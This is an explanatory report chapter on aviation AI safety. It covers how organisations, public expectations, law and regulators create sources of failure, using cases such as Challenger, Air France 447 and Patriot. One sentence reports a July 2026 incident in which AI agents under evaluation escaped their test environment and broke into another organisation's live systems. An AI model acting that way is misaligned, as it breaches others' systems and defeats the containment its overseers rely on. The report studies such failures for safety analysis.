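| MK30 crane collisions, October 2025 | Role not established | A newly raised crane | Organisational: a five-hour gap between obstacle scans |
| JetBlue A320, October 2025 | None | Radiation, suspected | Technical: a vulnerable flight computer |

An organisational entry does not necessarily mean that someone made a bad decision. Ingenuity's team kept flying the demonstrator after it had travelled more than 30 times as far as planned, with nobody aboard or beneath it. An airline that took a similar risk with passengers would get the same code, so the code cannot replace the severity class.

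## Organisational sources: how the AI is built, bought and worked with

Organisations create sources of failure through their decisions about training, staffing, buying and testing. The effects often appear first at a workstation, where a pilot or controller has to decide whether to rely on the AI's output. An analyst can start at the workstation and then ask who arranged the work that way.

### Over-reliance, lost skill and unclear handover

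Automation bias, or trusting a machine too readily, can lead people to follow wrong advice despite contrary evidence, or to miss a problem because no alarm has sounded. A pilot using the runway camera might follow a false centreline even though the runway lights are visibly off to one side, or stop looking for the lights because the display shows no warning.

A reliable machine makes checking seem pointless, so carelessness is seldom a good explanation when people fail to check it. At a rate of ten false positions in 200,000 approaches, a pilot who flies 300 approaches a year would meet one about once in 67 years, and practically every check would confirm that the camera is right. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) argue in *Unsafe at any AUC* that people make poor backups for automation because, without active control, they become complacent and lose track of the situation.

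It can be hard to tell whether operators relied too much on a system or had no alternative. In 2003, during the Iraq War, the US Army's Patriot missile batteries shot down two friendly aircraft. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) describes the crews as inexperienced and too reliant on the system's automated output. But the system was bad at telling friend from foe and gave the crews very little time or information to overrule it, so more sceptical crews might not have done much better.

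Loss of skill takes longer to show. A pilot who seldom lands by hand gets worse at it, and a new pilot may never become good. The skill is then missing when the camera fails. Safety analysts can lose skills in the same way. Flight Safety Foundation's *Data and AI for Operational Safety* (2026), the report of a meeting of about 240 aviation professionals in Brussels, lists the gradual erosion of expertise and critical thinking among the risks of using AI in safety work. It also suggests that AI could reduce the differences between junior and senior analysts. Both could happen at once if junior analysts use AI to reach good conclusions without learning to recognise bad ones.

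Handover is unclear when nobody is sure who or what has control. The USS *John S. McCain*, a US Navy destroyer, turned suddenly and hit an oil tanker near Singapore in 2017, and ten sailors died. About an hour earlier, the captain had switched the navigation system to a backup mode that let crew in different parts of the ship take over the steering. According to Ding, this led to confusion over which station controlled which propeller.

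The *McCain* had conventional automation. A learned component may also fail to detect when it should hand over. If the runway camera signals at a height of 60 metres that it has lost the runway, and the aircraft is descending at 3.5 metres a second, the pilot has 17 seconds to notice, find the runway and correct the path. If the camera doesn't detect its error, the pilot gets no handover.

The organisational source of such a lapse might be a training programme with no manual landings or a procedure that does not state who has control.

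### One failure in a landing sequence

Engineers can look for such problems before a system enters service. Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a method with five steps:

1. Draw a diagram of the work, with a separate lane for each person and machine. Each lane repeats a cycle of observing, making sense of the situation, deciding and acting.
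2. Mark every point at which information or a command passes between a person and a machine.
3. Go through a general list of failure modes for each of these exchanges.
4. Rewrite the relevant ones in terms of the particular system.
5. Trace each failure mode back to its causes and forward to its effects.

The general list covers the human and machine sides of an exchange. On the human side, the analyst asks whether people use the output as the designer intended and, if not, whether they misuse, abuse or ignore it. The table lists the six questions for the machine side, with illustrative failures for a tool that gives controllers the order in which to land aircraft.

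| Property | Question | Possible failure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How likely is an acceptable output? | The proposed order leaves too little space between two aircraft |
| Bias | Do the unacceptable outputs have a pattern? | The tool nearly always delays small aircraft |
| Variability | Does the same input give the same output? | Two controllers with identical traffic get different advice |
| Stability | How much does a small change in the input matter? | A ten-second delay to one flight reshuffles the whole queue |
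| Uncertainty | Does the tool take account of doubt and report it? | It treats a rough fuel estimate as exact |
| Robustness | Does performance decline gently near the limits of the design? | Advice becomes useless when an unplanned arrival joins a full queue |

Larwood and colleagues work through an invented case of this kind. An aircraft's crew asks for an unplanned landing, and both the controller and the AI work out where to fit the aircraft into the landing sequence. The controller can then follow the AI's recommendation or use a different plan. The case draws on an incident in December 2023, in which a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after its crew had declared a fuel emergency.

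One general failure mode is that a person can't understand the output in time. For this tool, the failure is worded as "the recommendation is incomprehensible to the operator". Tracing it backwards gives two possible causes. The traffic may be at the edge of what the tool's designers planned for, which makes its advice worse, or small changes in the input may keep changing the recommended sequence.

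Tracing it forwards leads to the controller's choice between the two plans. At best, the controller loses some time and gets no benefit from the tool. If this happens repeatedly, the controller may stop looking at the recommendations, including the good ones, which is disuse. Or the controller may accept a recommendation without understanding it, which is misuse.

The same failure can therefore push people in opposite directions, and a remedy for one response may encourage the other. If managers tell controllers to trust the tool more, fewer will ignore it but more may follow it blindly. It is safer to remove the cause, for example by having the tool keep its recommendation until a new sequence is clearly better. Larwood and colleagues also suggest watching for unusual patterns in how often operators accept advice. A high acceptance rate can reflect good judgement, however. If 98 out of 100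 recommendations were sound, a controller may be right to accept 98, so it is important to check how the controller handled the two bad ones.

The method makes analysts examine exchanges that a component-by-component FMEA could miss. But Larwood and colleagues give no fixed procedure for the tracing step. Their example is a demonstration on paper, so it does not show that the method finds more problems than a good discussion with controllers would. The method also reveals little about the organisation, so an analyst still has to ask who bought the tool, whether controllers tried it under a heavy workload, and why nobody corrected it once controllers began to ignore it.

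### Challenger and the normalisation of deviance

A whole organisation can get used to a warning. On 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, the contractor for the space shuttle's solid rocket boosters, argued against launching *Challenger* the next morning. The forecast was below freezing, and they feared the cold would make the rubber O-rings sealing the boosters fail. The launch went ahead, and the shuttle broke apart after 73 seconds, killing all seven astronauts.

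Engineers had documented erosion of the O-rings on earlier flights. Each time the shuttle returned safely, the damage looked more acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this the *normalisation of deviance*, in which people come to regard a departure from a safety norm as normal because it has not yet led to disaster. On Vaughan's account, the managers sincerely believed the launch was safe, because over years of decisions they had learned to read the evidence that way.

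The reasoning was poor even apart from the cold. The shuttle had flown 24 times before. If each flight had carried a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe flights in a row would still have been 0.96²⁴, about 38 per cent. So the record was compatible with a risk that no airline would accept.

Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, apply the idea to companies that develop the most capable AI models. They take four mechanisms from earlier research on organisational failure:

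- Under production pressure, people come to see safety work as delay. Competition between AI companies, and between the United States and China, puts the burden of proof on staff who urge caution.
- After earlier successes, people take the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. When a model passes its tests and causes no visible harm, it becomes harder to argue for stricter tests of the next one.
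- In a large organisation, divided work and layers of reporting can keep warnings from those with the power to act. Barkett and colleagues call this structural secrecy, and it needs no deliberate concealment.
- Over time, independent overseers come to depend on the organisations they oversee. AI developers largely write, apply and enforce their own safety policies.

The mechanisms have some general support. Barkett and colleagues cite a review of 33 studies that found normalisation of deviance in all the industries it covered, including aviation, nuclear power and healthcare. The evidence that it is happening at AI companies is weaker. Safety researchers have left these companies and publicly criticised their priorities, and the companies have revised their safety policies. Barkett and colleagues acknowledge that this could also reflect organisations learning under difficult conditions.

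They also mention a July 2026 incident in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped their test environment and broke into another organisation's live systems. The incident showed that containment could fail, but it is not enough on its own to establish normalisation, which would require staff to have grown used to earlier warnings.

Barkett and colleagues suggest telling the two explanations apart by looking at when companies change their policies. Policies should change after new safety findings if companies are learning, but loosen after competitive events, such as a rival's release, if they are normalising deviance. Past disasters cannot settle the question, because researchers chose them for their detailed records. Many organisations may have drifted in the same way without an accident, and a comparison would have to include them.

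An aerospace analyst can apply a similar test to a single component. Suppose a runway camera is allowed to lose sight of the runway for at most one second, but sometimes loses it for two. After a hundred safe landings, the engineers raise the limit to two seconds. They learned something if they raised it because new tests showed that the autopilot could tolerate the longer gap, but they normalised the fault if their only evidence was the hundred safe landings. The dated record of the change should show which evidence they relied on.

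### Six unlearned lessons

Kroll and colleagues draw on a wider range of disasters. They group the organisational conditions behind these disasters into six "unlearned lessons" and match each lesson with a counterpart in AI. The last column of the table contains an assessment of the comparison.

| Lesson | Accident or collapse | AI counterpart | How well the comparison holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor risk perception | *Challenger*: NASA lost sight of the safe temperature range | A healthcare model used past spending to measure need, and underestimated the needs of Black patients | Partly. *Challenger*'s engineers gave a warning, whereas the model's developers did not see that their measure hid the problem |
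| Incentives | Boeing 737 MAX: business pressure weakened safety work | Companies reward releases and growth, and safety reviewers have no veto | Plausible, but hard to connect to a particular AI failure |
| Permanent rush | USS *Scorpion*: the Navy cut back an overhaul before the submarine was lost | Rapid product cycles, with trial versions that other systems soon depend on | Weak for the *Scorpion*, because nobody has established why it sank |
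| No bad news | Silicon Valley Bank: a stress test showed a danger, and the bank changed the test's assumptions | A former employee testified that Meta ignored research on Instagram's harm to teenage girls | Good on unwelcome findings, though neither case is a physical accident |
| Safe components do not make a safe system | Chernobyl: operators insisted that they had followed procedure, and investigators found no specific component failure | Developers test a model, add filters and treat the whole system as safe | Strong, because it depends on how parts interact and not on any likeness between reactors and software |
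| Kick the can | Air France 447: the pilots took the blame for a crash that arose between them and the automation | A person "in the loop" has to catch the machine's mistakes | Strong. The Uber crash is an example in an automated vehicle |

The lessons are better for raising questions than for counting causes, because they overlap. Chernobyl appears under three of them: permanent rush, safe components and kick the can. The cancelled night flights in the runway example could go under incentives or permanent rush. Kroll and colleagues use the disasters as illustrations and do not test how often the same conditions end in disaster.

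They also argue that AI systems are less novel than many developers assume, so safety science already has much to offer. This is convincing for organisations, since a late programme can cut short the testing of a neural network just as it can the maintenance of a submarine, but less so for the learned component, which has no complete specification to check against. The lack of a specification also creates some organisational problems of its own.

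### Different methods, closed models and frequent updates

Competent machine-learning developers and safety engineers can still leave a gap between their work, because developers usually train a network to reduce its average error across all examples, while safety engineers care most about situations in which an error could kill. The National Academies committee suggests dividing the operating conditions into scenarios and setting accuracy targets that reflect the possible harm in each. Developers can then plot accuracy against the amount of training data to estimate how much more they need. For the runway camera, a plot for night approaches could have shown the managers how much accuracy they would give up by stopping data collection after nine nights.

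Safety engineering also keeps the people who check a system separate from those who build it. The National Academies report extends this separation to data: the checking team writes its own data requirements and collects its own examples. If both teams used images from the same nine nights, the test images would lack the same dark runways as the training images. These proposals come from comparing the two fields' methods, so they don't show how often real teams have these problems.

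The aircraft's maker may not have built the model. Davis, Martin and Moon (2026) point out in *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* that the integrator, the company that fits a supplier's model into a larger system, may have to answer for failures of a technology it barely controls. They compare this with aerospace, where companies have audited the integration of parts since the 1960s. Such audits require independent auditors, a traceable process and evidence from the level at which a fault would appear. For example, a fault that arises between the camera and the autopilot requires a test of both together.

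AI has little to match this. Davis and colleagues screened 4,259 documents on AI audits and found 58 in which integration was a central concern. About two-thirds of those proposed an approach instead of applying an existing one, and only 5 per cent dealt with transport. They searched in November 2024, so the figures exclude the two years of rapid development since.

Dependence on a supplier can cause a failure. Davis and colleagues describe how Belo, an Argentine financial technology company, lost access to Anthropic's Claude model without warning, which disrupted service for more than 60 accounts. An airline might similarly lose a maintenance assistant overnight. In guideword terms, this would be an omission with a contract as its source. The Flight Safety Foundation report advises buyers to settle data rights, transparency expectations and an exit plan before they depend on a vendor. A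 contract can require the vendor to share test results and give notice of changes, but it can't make the model's workings understandable to the buyer.

Models may also change faster than safety engineers can review them. The National Academies committee expects many systems to encounter unforeseen objects and situations, so developers will have to keep collecting data and retraining. Each new version needs a full set of tests, because retraining can make a network perform worse in other situations, as it did with TaxiNet.

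If a supplier updates a model every month and a safety review takes three months, the operator has to choose between a version with a known weakness and one that nobody has reviewed. Waiting is not always safer, particularly if the update corrects a dangerous error. But an update can also do sudden, widespread damage. Kroll and colleagues cite a faulty update to a security program that stopped computers around the world and disrupted transport.

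The Flight Safety Foundation report recommends tracking versions, monitoring for drift (a gradual loss of accuracy as operations change) and deciding in advance what will trigger retraining. It also advises running AI alongside existing methods before relying on it more heavily. However, an operator that gets its model over the internet can take these precautions only if the supplier announces changes and keeps the old version available.

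### Military software that users tested too late

Some accidents stem from how a system was bought many years earlier. Ding argues that studies of military accidents pay too much attention to crews and too little to procurement officials and contractors. Much military software goes through a "waterfall" process, in which developers write the requirements, then design, build and test the system in sequence. Users give their views near the end, when major changes are too expensive. The finished system can therefore have a confusing display, an undiscovered hazard, or a known hazard that nobody fixes.

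The cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people aboard. Its Aegis combat system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending, as an attacker might. The display did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare altitude readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer with combat experience who worked for the developer, RCA, had argued in the 1970s for an indicator that would show this. Jaffe told Ding that the Navy discussed the requirements with the developers in a single meeting of a few hours. The 153-page official report on the shootdown mentions the captain more than 70 times but never mentions RCA.

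The Patriot's difficulty in identifying friendly aircraft in 2003 was also already known from training exercises, and an official task force could not understand why nobody had pushed through a proper remedy. In 1991, a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran had caused a Patriot battery to miss a missile that killed 28 American soldiers in Saudi Arabia. Specialists had already written a correction, but they gave it low priority because they did not expect crews to run the computer for so long without restarting it.

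On the *McCain*, designers had replaced mechanical throttles with touch screens. The Navy had not consulted its own experts on how people use equipment. The crews it surveyed after the collision overwhelmingly preferred mechanical controls.

Ding contrasts these cases with the evacuation of Kabul in 2021, when the US military and its partners flew out more than 120,000 people. The US Air Force planned the flights with software from Kessel Run, its own development unit, which worked in short cycles with frequent user feedback. When the number of flights overloaded the program, the developers used this feedback to fix it within 12 hours.

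Two older theories offer rival explanations. According to normal accident theory, accidents are unavoidable in systems with many complex interactions and little time to correct mistakes. Research on high-reliability organisations instead emphasises experienced crews, learning from mistakes and flexible authority. Ding's explanation fits best where somebody knew about the hazard beforehand, as with the Patriot's timing error. It fits less well for the second aircraft that a Patriot shot down in 2003. Several radars following the same aircraft had produced a false missile track, an interaction that would have been hard to find during development. The *McCain*'s crew was also tired and poorly trained, which fits the high-reliability account.

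Kabul is weak evidence for the benefits of short development cycles. It was a single 17-day operation, and the software planned flights rather than controlling weapons. All of Ding's cases are American, and none separates the effect of the development process from the effects of training, complexity and the pressure of events. The cases still show that an investigation confined to the crew can miss decisions that made the crew's mistake more likely.

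Frequent revision is mostly compatible with careful safety review if it happens early. Pilots could try a prototype of the runway camera's display in a simulator and change the requirements before assurance work begins. After approval, every change needs new evidence. Ding also doubts that continuous updating would suit systems such as nuclear command and control.

### What safety management and safety culture can do

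A safety management system is an organisation's routine for finding hazards, assigning someone to deal with them and checking whether the remedy worked. Safety culture is the shared values and habits that affect whether people follow the routine when it is inconvenient. Kirwan (2024) describes the safety management system as competence and safety culture as the motivation to use it, in *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Future Aviation Safety Culture*.

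Kirwan examined how AI assistants might affect safety culture, using a questionnaire from EUROCONTROL, the European air traffic organisation. It has 48 items, such as whether colleagues are committed to safety, and organisations in 33 countries have used it. Aviation had no assistants as autonomous as those Kirwan had in mind, so there were no users to survey. Instead, three safety culture specialists went through the items and judged how such an assistant might change the answers.

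They expected the largest effects on colleagues' commitment to safety, on fair treatment and reporting, and on the handling of risk. Staff might worry less about safety if the assistant seemed to take care of it. They might speak less openly if managers could read its recordings, or distrust the assistant if they feared prosecution whether or not they followed its advice. An assistant that learned from people could also learn their tolerance for risk. One item, about whether maintenance staff consult operational staff, led them to ask who may adjust the assistant and who has to be told.

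The specialists found roughly as many possible benefits. An assistant could flag an unsafe decision, make it easier to report incidents and reveal where written procedures don't match the work. Kirwan calls the analysis speculative and planned a second exercise for 2025, with people who had used prototypes in realistic simulations. HAIKU, the project that funded the study, also produced guidance on safety culture, according to CORDIS, the European Union's database of research results. Such guidance can help a company choose safeguards, but it isn't evidence that they work.

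The Brussels participants proposed more specific safeguards. Before an organisation starts using an AI tool, it should name the people responsible for the data, the model's performance, the human review and any corrective action. The tool should be able to report low confidence, and staff should practise what to do when it fails. A person should review its findings before they lead to safety action. The report presents these as topics for discussion, mainly about AI that analyses safety data, and does not measure their effect. Mandatory review may also let errors through, because a reviewer who has approved 200 correct findings in a row may barely read the next one.

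Kroll and colleagues warn against treating culture as something managers can install. They cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was insincere or the group saw it as a formality. A useful critic needs independence, access to information, protection from retaliation and some power over the decision. *Challenger*'s engineers spoke up but lacked the power to stop the launch.

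For the same reason, "poor safety culture" is too vague to be a useful entry in a classification, just as "weather" is. The analyst should name the decision that mattered, who made it and what they knew. Having a safety programme also proves little about an organisation's safety culture. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs* reports that audits of air traffic organisations check whether they have surveyed their safety culture and have a plan to improve it. An organisation could have both the survey and the plan and still ignore controllers who complain about a new tool.

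An airline could measure some of these effects by inserting false runway positions into simulator sessions, recording how many pilots notice and how quickly, and repeating the test after the pilots have used the camera for six months. It could also assign some crews at random to regular manual landings to find out whether practice preserves their skill. A questionnaire can't replace these tests, because pilots may sincerely report that they still check the runway lights when they have largely stopped looking.

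## Societal and political sources: public expectations, law, regulators and conflict

Societal and political sources of failure put pressure on an organisation from outside. Societal sources arise from what the public, professions and markets expect or do, such as passengers wanting cheap flights. Political sources arise from the decisions of governments, regulators and armed forces, such as a legislature setting the regulator's budget or an army jamming the satellite signals that an airliner uses. A source is political if whoever created the condition used public authority to do so, for example through a law, a budget, an approval or a military order.

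Asking who could have prevented the condition does not help, because a government could forbid almost anything. In the runway example, the remote town's wish for an evening service is a societal source. If a ministry pays the airline to provide it, the payment is a political source. The table shows how the test applies to some less obvious cases.

| Condition | Source | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Airlines cut crew costs because passengers choose the cheapest fare | Societal | Buyers and sellers acted in a market |
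| A regulator lets airlines fly with one pilot in the cockpit | Political | It used its power to approve |
| An industry committee finishes a safety standard late | Societal | The committee can't make its standard binding |
| A regulator writes no guidance until the standard appears | Political | It chose to wait |
| An air force trains its own drone crews badly | Organisational | The air force is the operator under study |
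| An air force jams signals that a passing airliner needs | Political | It used state power on somebody else's aircraft |

An entry such as "public distrust" or "weak regulation" should explain how the condition leads to a failure mode, usually through a decision by the maker or the operator. The condition changes that decision, which leaves a fault in place or removes a safeguard, and the failure mode then occurs or goes unnoticed. The analyst should mark any step that lacks evidence as a conjecture.

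### Public trust that is too high or too low

When Airbus introduced the A320, its first airliner with computers between the pilot and the control surfaces, a newspaper quoted an expert promising that the aircraft would protect people "from any dumb moves by the pilot". In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) gives this as an example of overestimating machines and underestimating people, a habit that historians have found in many periods.

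Such trust can lead an airline to spend less on pilot training. If passengers, insurers and managers all believe that the runway camera is almost never wrong, nobody objects when the airline drops the simulator session in which pilots practise spotting its errors. The camera's neural network may still place the centreline eight metres too far left on a dark approach, and the pilot will not have practised noticing the mistake.

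One of the seven guiding principles in the FAA's 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* is to avoid personifying AI. A human copilot who can't see the runway will normally say so, but a neural network may keep supplying position estimates. Pilots who think of the network as a colleague may therefore expect the wrong kind of failure. For this reason, the FAA holds that AI cannot be a copilot, although it can perform autopilot functions. EASA's 2024 guidance, by contrast, uses a "virtual co-pilot" as an example of a Level 2B system.

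Trust can also be too low. Suppose newspapers report false alarms from a device that warns of an occupied runway, and a pilots' association advises its members to switch it off. The maker corrects the fault, but the association does not withdraw its advice. A year later, a crew that has switched the device off lands on an occupied runway. The missing warning is an omission with a societal source. This scenario is conjectural because cockpits contain too little AI for distrust of it to have caused many failures. EASA warns authorities, however, that human operators may under-trust AI as well as over-trust it.

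EASA makes ethics and societal acceptance one of the four themes of its AI framework. The FAA leaves societal questions out because its authority covers the safety of flight, though it would treat bias as a safety matter if, for example, a system that monitors pilots' health worked better for some ethnic groups than for others. An analyst who uses only the FAA's roadmap to identify sources of failure is therefore unlikely to consider public trust.

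### Commercial pressure for fewer pilots

Pilots are expensive, so any system that could replace them has an obvious market. *FAA Issues First Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (Weitering, 2024) reports that EASA, in its roadmap, expects pilot assistance and teamwork between people and AI this decade and fully autonomous airliners around 2050. The FAA does not predict when airlines will adopt AI. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that EASA's June 2026 concept paper already covers operations in which the human user is remote or absent.

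A second pilot can catch errors that the first one misses. Suppose each pilot would miss a false camera position on one approach in ten. If they check independently, both would miss it on one approach in a hundred, so removing one pilot makes an unnoticed error ten times as likely. The actual difference is probably smaller, because the same display can mislead both pilots.

The change can also make the severity class wrong, even if the airline doesn't alter the software. Analysts may have classed the loss of the camera as major because one pilot could fly while the other worked out what had happened. For a pilot who has to do both, the same failure may be hazardous, and the component would then need more rigorous assurance than it received.

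Uber removed a human check when it went from two operators per test car to one. In aviation, a similar change would need the regulator's approval. An EASA research project concluded in 2025 that it could not sufficiently demonstrate that flying with one pilot at the controls during cruise is as safe as flying with two. If a regulator later approves the practice, an investigator should record the commercial pressure and the approval as separate sources of failure.

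### Blame and the moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for a person who absorbs the blame when an automated system fails, despite having limited control over it. The blame protects the technology's reputation and harms the nearest human operator.

Elish's aviation case is Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 on its way from Brazil to France. Ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot could not work without this measurement, so the pilots had to fly the aircraft themselves, and they also lost its automatic protection against stalling. An aircraft stalls when its wings meet the air too steeply to produce enough lift. The remedy is to lower the nose, but one of the pilots pulled it up.

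The aircraft's design made recovery harder. The pilots' controls were not linked, so neither could feel that one was pushing forward while the other pulled back. As the angle between the wing and the air grew to 41 degrees, the computer rejected the measurement as invalid and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the correct action, the measurement became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the sea four minutes and twenty seconds after the tubes froze, and all 228 people aboard died.

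The BEA listed several causes, including feedback from the aircraft's systems, training and the crew's response. American news reports concentrated on the pilots' loss of control. Airbus already knew that these tubes could ice up and had begun to replace them, but not yet on this aircraft. Elish found that a typical news report mentioned this in its second half.

Law and certification also place responsibility on the crew. A US regulation makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and courts have consistently upheld it. The autopilot meets its certification standard if it gives the pilot a specified time to take control. Because the autopilot on Flight 447 did what the standard required, and no certificate covered its interaction with the crew, the crew was formally the only part that could have malfunctioned.

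Operators do not always take the blame. In the 1980s a computerised radiotherapy machine, the Therac-25, gave patients massive overdoses in at least six accidents, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, when inquiries had already found fault with the manufacturer, and that the technicians had no way to see the malfunction. Operators seem most likely to take the blame when an accident is reported immediately and they appear to have had a chance to prevent it.

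Elish's evidence comes from a few famous accidents and mostly American coverage of them, so it does not show how common the pattern is. The crumple zone idea also does not change the fact that the pilots of Flight 447 made a fatal mistake.

Blame for one accident can contribute to the next. If an inquiry blames only the pilot, the airline retrains its crews and the manufacturer leaves a misleading warning unchanged. Pilots who expect blame may also keep quiet about near misses, so the manufacturer does not learn that the warning misleads people. An analyst should therefore record blame as a societal source only when an earlier event was blamed on the operator and a known weakness stayed in service.

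Elish writes about blame, not theories of legal liability, but AI will complicate liability too. The FAA reasons in its roadmap that responsibility shifts from the operator to the system's designer as automation takes over human tasks, and that an AI system can't be accountable for anything. The rule on the pilot in command remains in place, and it is unclear how it fits with the FAA's reasoning when an AI system advises and a pilot decides.

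One such system is FOR-DEC AI, which helps crews compare options and was a finalist in an EASA competition in September 2026. Ryan quotes its maker, Kairós Aeroespacial, as saying that "the pilot remains the decision-maker". That may be a sensible design, but after an accident the same principle would place the blame on a pilot who perhaps had ten seconds to examine the options.

Advice given as probabilities also makes liability harder to assign. Innaxis, a research organisation that worked on digital assistants for aviation, expects their predictions to require new models of liability. For example, an assistant might give an approach an 80 per cent chance of staying stable. If that figure is right, about one in five such approaches will become unstable even though the assistant made no error and the pilot followed reasonable advice. A court would then have to decide whether 80 per cent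 was high enough to act on, and who should have set the minimum.

### Regulators without enough people or specialists

A regulator can miss a fault because its staff lack the time or knowledge to look for it. In the 2025 fiscal year the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) hired 338 safety inspectors and lost 424, according to its *Aviation Safety Oversight and Certification Workforce Plan*. It planned to hire 351 in 2026 and expects to lose an average of 292 a year over the next decade. The plan lists AI, machine learning, neural networks and machine vision among the technologies that create staffing challenges. To compete for recruits, the FAA can offer some of them a $25,000 incentive.

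These figures do not show that the FAA reviews AI badly. Inspectors mostly certify and oversee airlines, factories and other organisations, while a separate group of safety engineers evaluates designs. The FAA hired 60 engineers in 2025 and planned to hire 90 in 2026. It has also appointed a chief scientific adviser for AI and hired several certification specialists with AI experience. In its roadmap, the FAA acknowledges that it can't rely on conventional aviation experience with AI. It planned to start training its staff and outside designees in the safety weaknesses of AI in the third quarter of 2025.

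A shortage of specialists at the regulator could let a flawed runway camera into service. Suppose the maker submits an average error of 0.4 metres over 50,000 images. An engineer used to conventional avionics would check only that this meets the one-metre limit, but a specialist would also ask how many of the images showed dark runways. If the regulator has one such specialist for thirty projects, nobody may ask, and the network could enter service with a gap in its coverage of dark runways. To list a political source, an investigator would need to find that a budget or hiring decision left the regulator without the specialist. If the regulator was well staffed but forgot to ask, the source would be organisational.

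### Safety checks by the manufacturer's own staff

No regulator checks everything itself. The FAA authorises qualified people outside the agency, called designees, and whole organisations to do some of its approval work. At the end of 2025, 63 organisations and 1,889 individual designees held this authority in aircraft certification. At an authorised manufacturer, some employees examine their own company's designs on the FAA's behalf.

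There is a good case for this practice because the manufacturer's engineers know the design better than any outsider could, and approvals would take far longer without them. But the employee who asks for thirty more nights of test flights works for the company that would have to pay for them. If a manager persuades this employee to withdraw the request, the thin dataset passes and the FAA may never learn of the request. Congress tightened the system after the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, and the FAA has since revised its procedures to strengthen oversight of these employees and address interference in their work more clearly.

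Delegation is riskier for a learned component because outsiders can check less of it themselves. An FAA engineer can recalculate a bracket's strength from a drawing and the known properties of the metal, but recalculating the runway camera's reliability requires the images, the labels and a record of what the maker left out, all of which the maker holds. Because AI projects are novel, the FAA planned to take part in them directly, which should limit delegation at first. That protection may weaken as these projects become more common and no longer seem novel.

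### The rules in December 2026

Aviation has no finished set of rules for AI, but US rules already require any aircraft system, whatever technology it uses, to perform its intended function without creating an unacceptable hazard. Manufacturers lack an agreed way to show that a learned component satisfies such rules.

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposal, which sets general standards for trustworthy AI. It covers assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. A second proposal, which EASA planned for 2026 (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*), is to apply these standards to particular areas of aviation. The EASA terms of reference list regulations that the work may affect, including those on crew and controller licences, air traffic management, airports and airspace for drones.

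The technical detail is to come largely from a joint standard, known as ARP6983 in the United States and ED-324 in Europe. In 2019, SAE International, an engineering society, and EUROCAE, a European body for aviation electronics standards, set up a joint committee to develop it. The committee first reviewed existing standards. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* presents that review and explains why developers can't reliably use those standards for AI. In August 2025 the committee expected to publish the joint standard in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). EUROCAE's working-group page, *WG-114*, now lists it as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026.

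The European Union's AI Act applies to aviation mostly indirectly. Under Article 108, the European Commission must take the Act's requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes certain aviation rules about AI systems that are safety components. Aviation keeps its own authorities and approval procedures. The European Union extended the Commission's duty in July 2026, and *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act*, a commentary on the amendment, explains that seven more articles of the aviation regulation now contain it.

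| Rule or standard | Position | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| EASA's general proposal | Comments closed in March 2026; Ryan reported in September that EASA had not yet replied | Replies and a final text |
| EASA's second proposal | Still to come in September 2026 | Requirements for each area of aviation |
| EASA's concept paper, third issue | Ten-week consultation from June 2026 | Final guidance, including for Level 3 |
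| FAA's roadmap | First version, 2024 | Agreed methods for the most critical learned components, which the FAA thought possible in three to five years |
| ARP6983/ED-324 | Draft | Publication, then supporting papers and worked cases in June 2027 |
| EU AI Act | In force since August 2024 | Aviation rules that reflect its requirements |

The July 2026 amendment also postponed the Act's main duties for high-risk AI in regulated products to August 2028, because standards were late and countries had been slow to set up enforcement authorities. Aircraft makers' requirements will come through EASA's rules, so that date is not their deadline.

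In its roadmap, the FAA distinguishes *learned* AI, which stays fixed after training, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in service. The FAA gives learning AI a lower priority and expects research on how to assure its safety to take more than three years. A runway camera that retrained itself after each landing would therefore have no clear route to approval in the United States for some time.

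Unfinished rules can lead to failures if each manufacturer negotiates what evidence it must provide. For example, one regulator's engineer might require a runway-detection camera to be tested separately at night, while another might accept an average of day and night results for a different camera. Both cameras would then be approved, even though only one works on dark runways.

### When caution costs safety

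Strict or slow regulation can make flying less safe, because older systems stay in use while new ones await approval. Barr and Imroz (2025), in *A cross-regional review of AI safety regulations in the commercial aviation industry*, note that unfinished standards could delay beneficial technology, although they insist that aviation must not compromise public safety for progress. The FAA acknowledges in its roadmap that uncertainty about acceptable methods is a barrier to the market. Research can also be slow to reach publication. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US government report on how to verify such systems, was published in June 2026 and covers work that ended in September 2024.

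AI already benefits aviation. The latest standards for airborne collision avoidance use risk models developed through machine learning, replacing an older design that engineers built around particular scenarios.

Whether a delay is worthwhile depends on what the review finds. Suppose a new warning system would prevent two accidents a year. During a three-year review, six accidents would happen that the system would have prevented. If the review uncovers a fault that would have caused one accident a year for ten years before anybody traced it, the delay prevents ten accidents and allows six. If the review finds nothing, the only benefit is more confidence in the system. Nobody knows beforehand what a review will find, and regulators have reason not to guess, since the cockpit assistant that Arnold and colleagues tested helped in one version and could have done harm in another.

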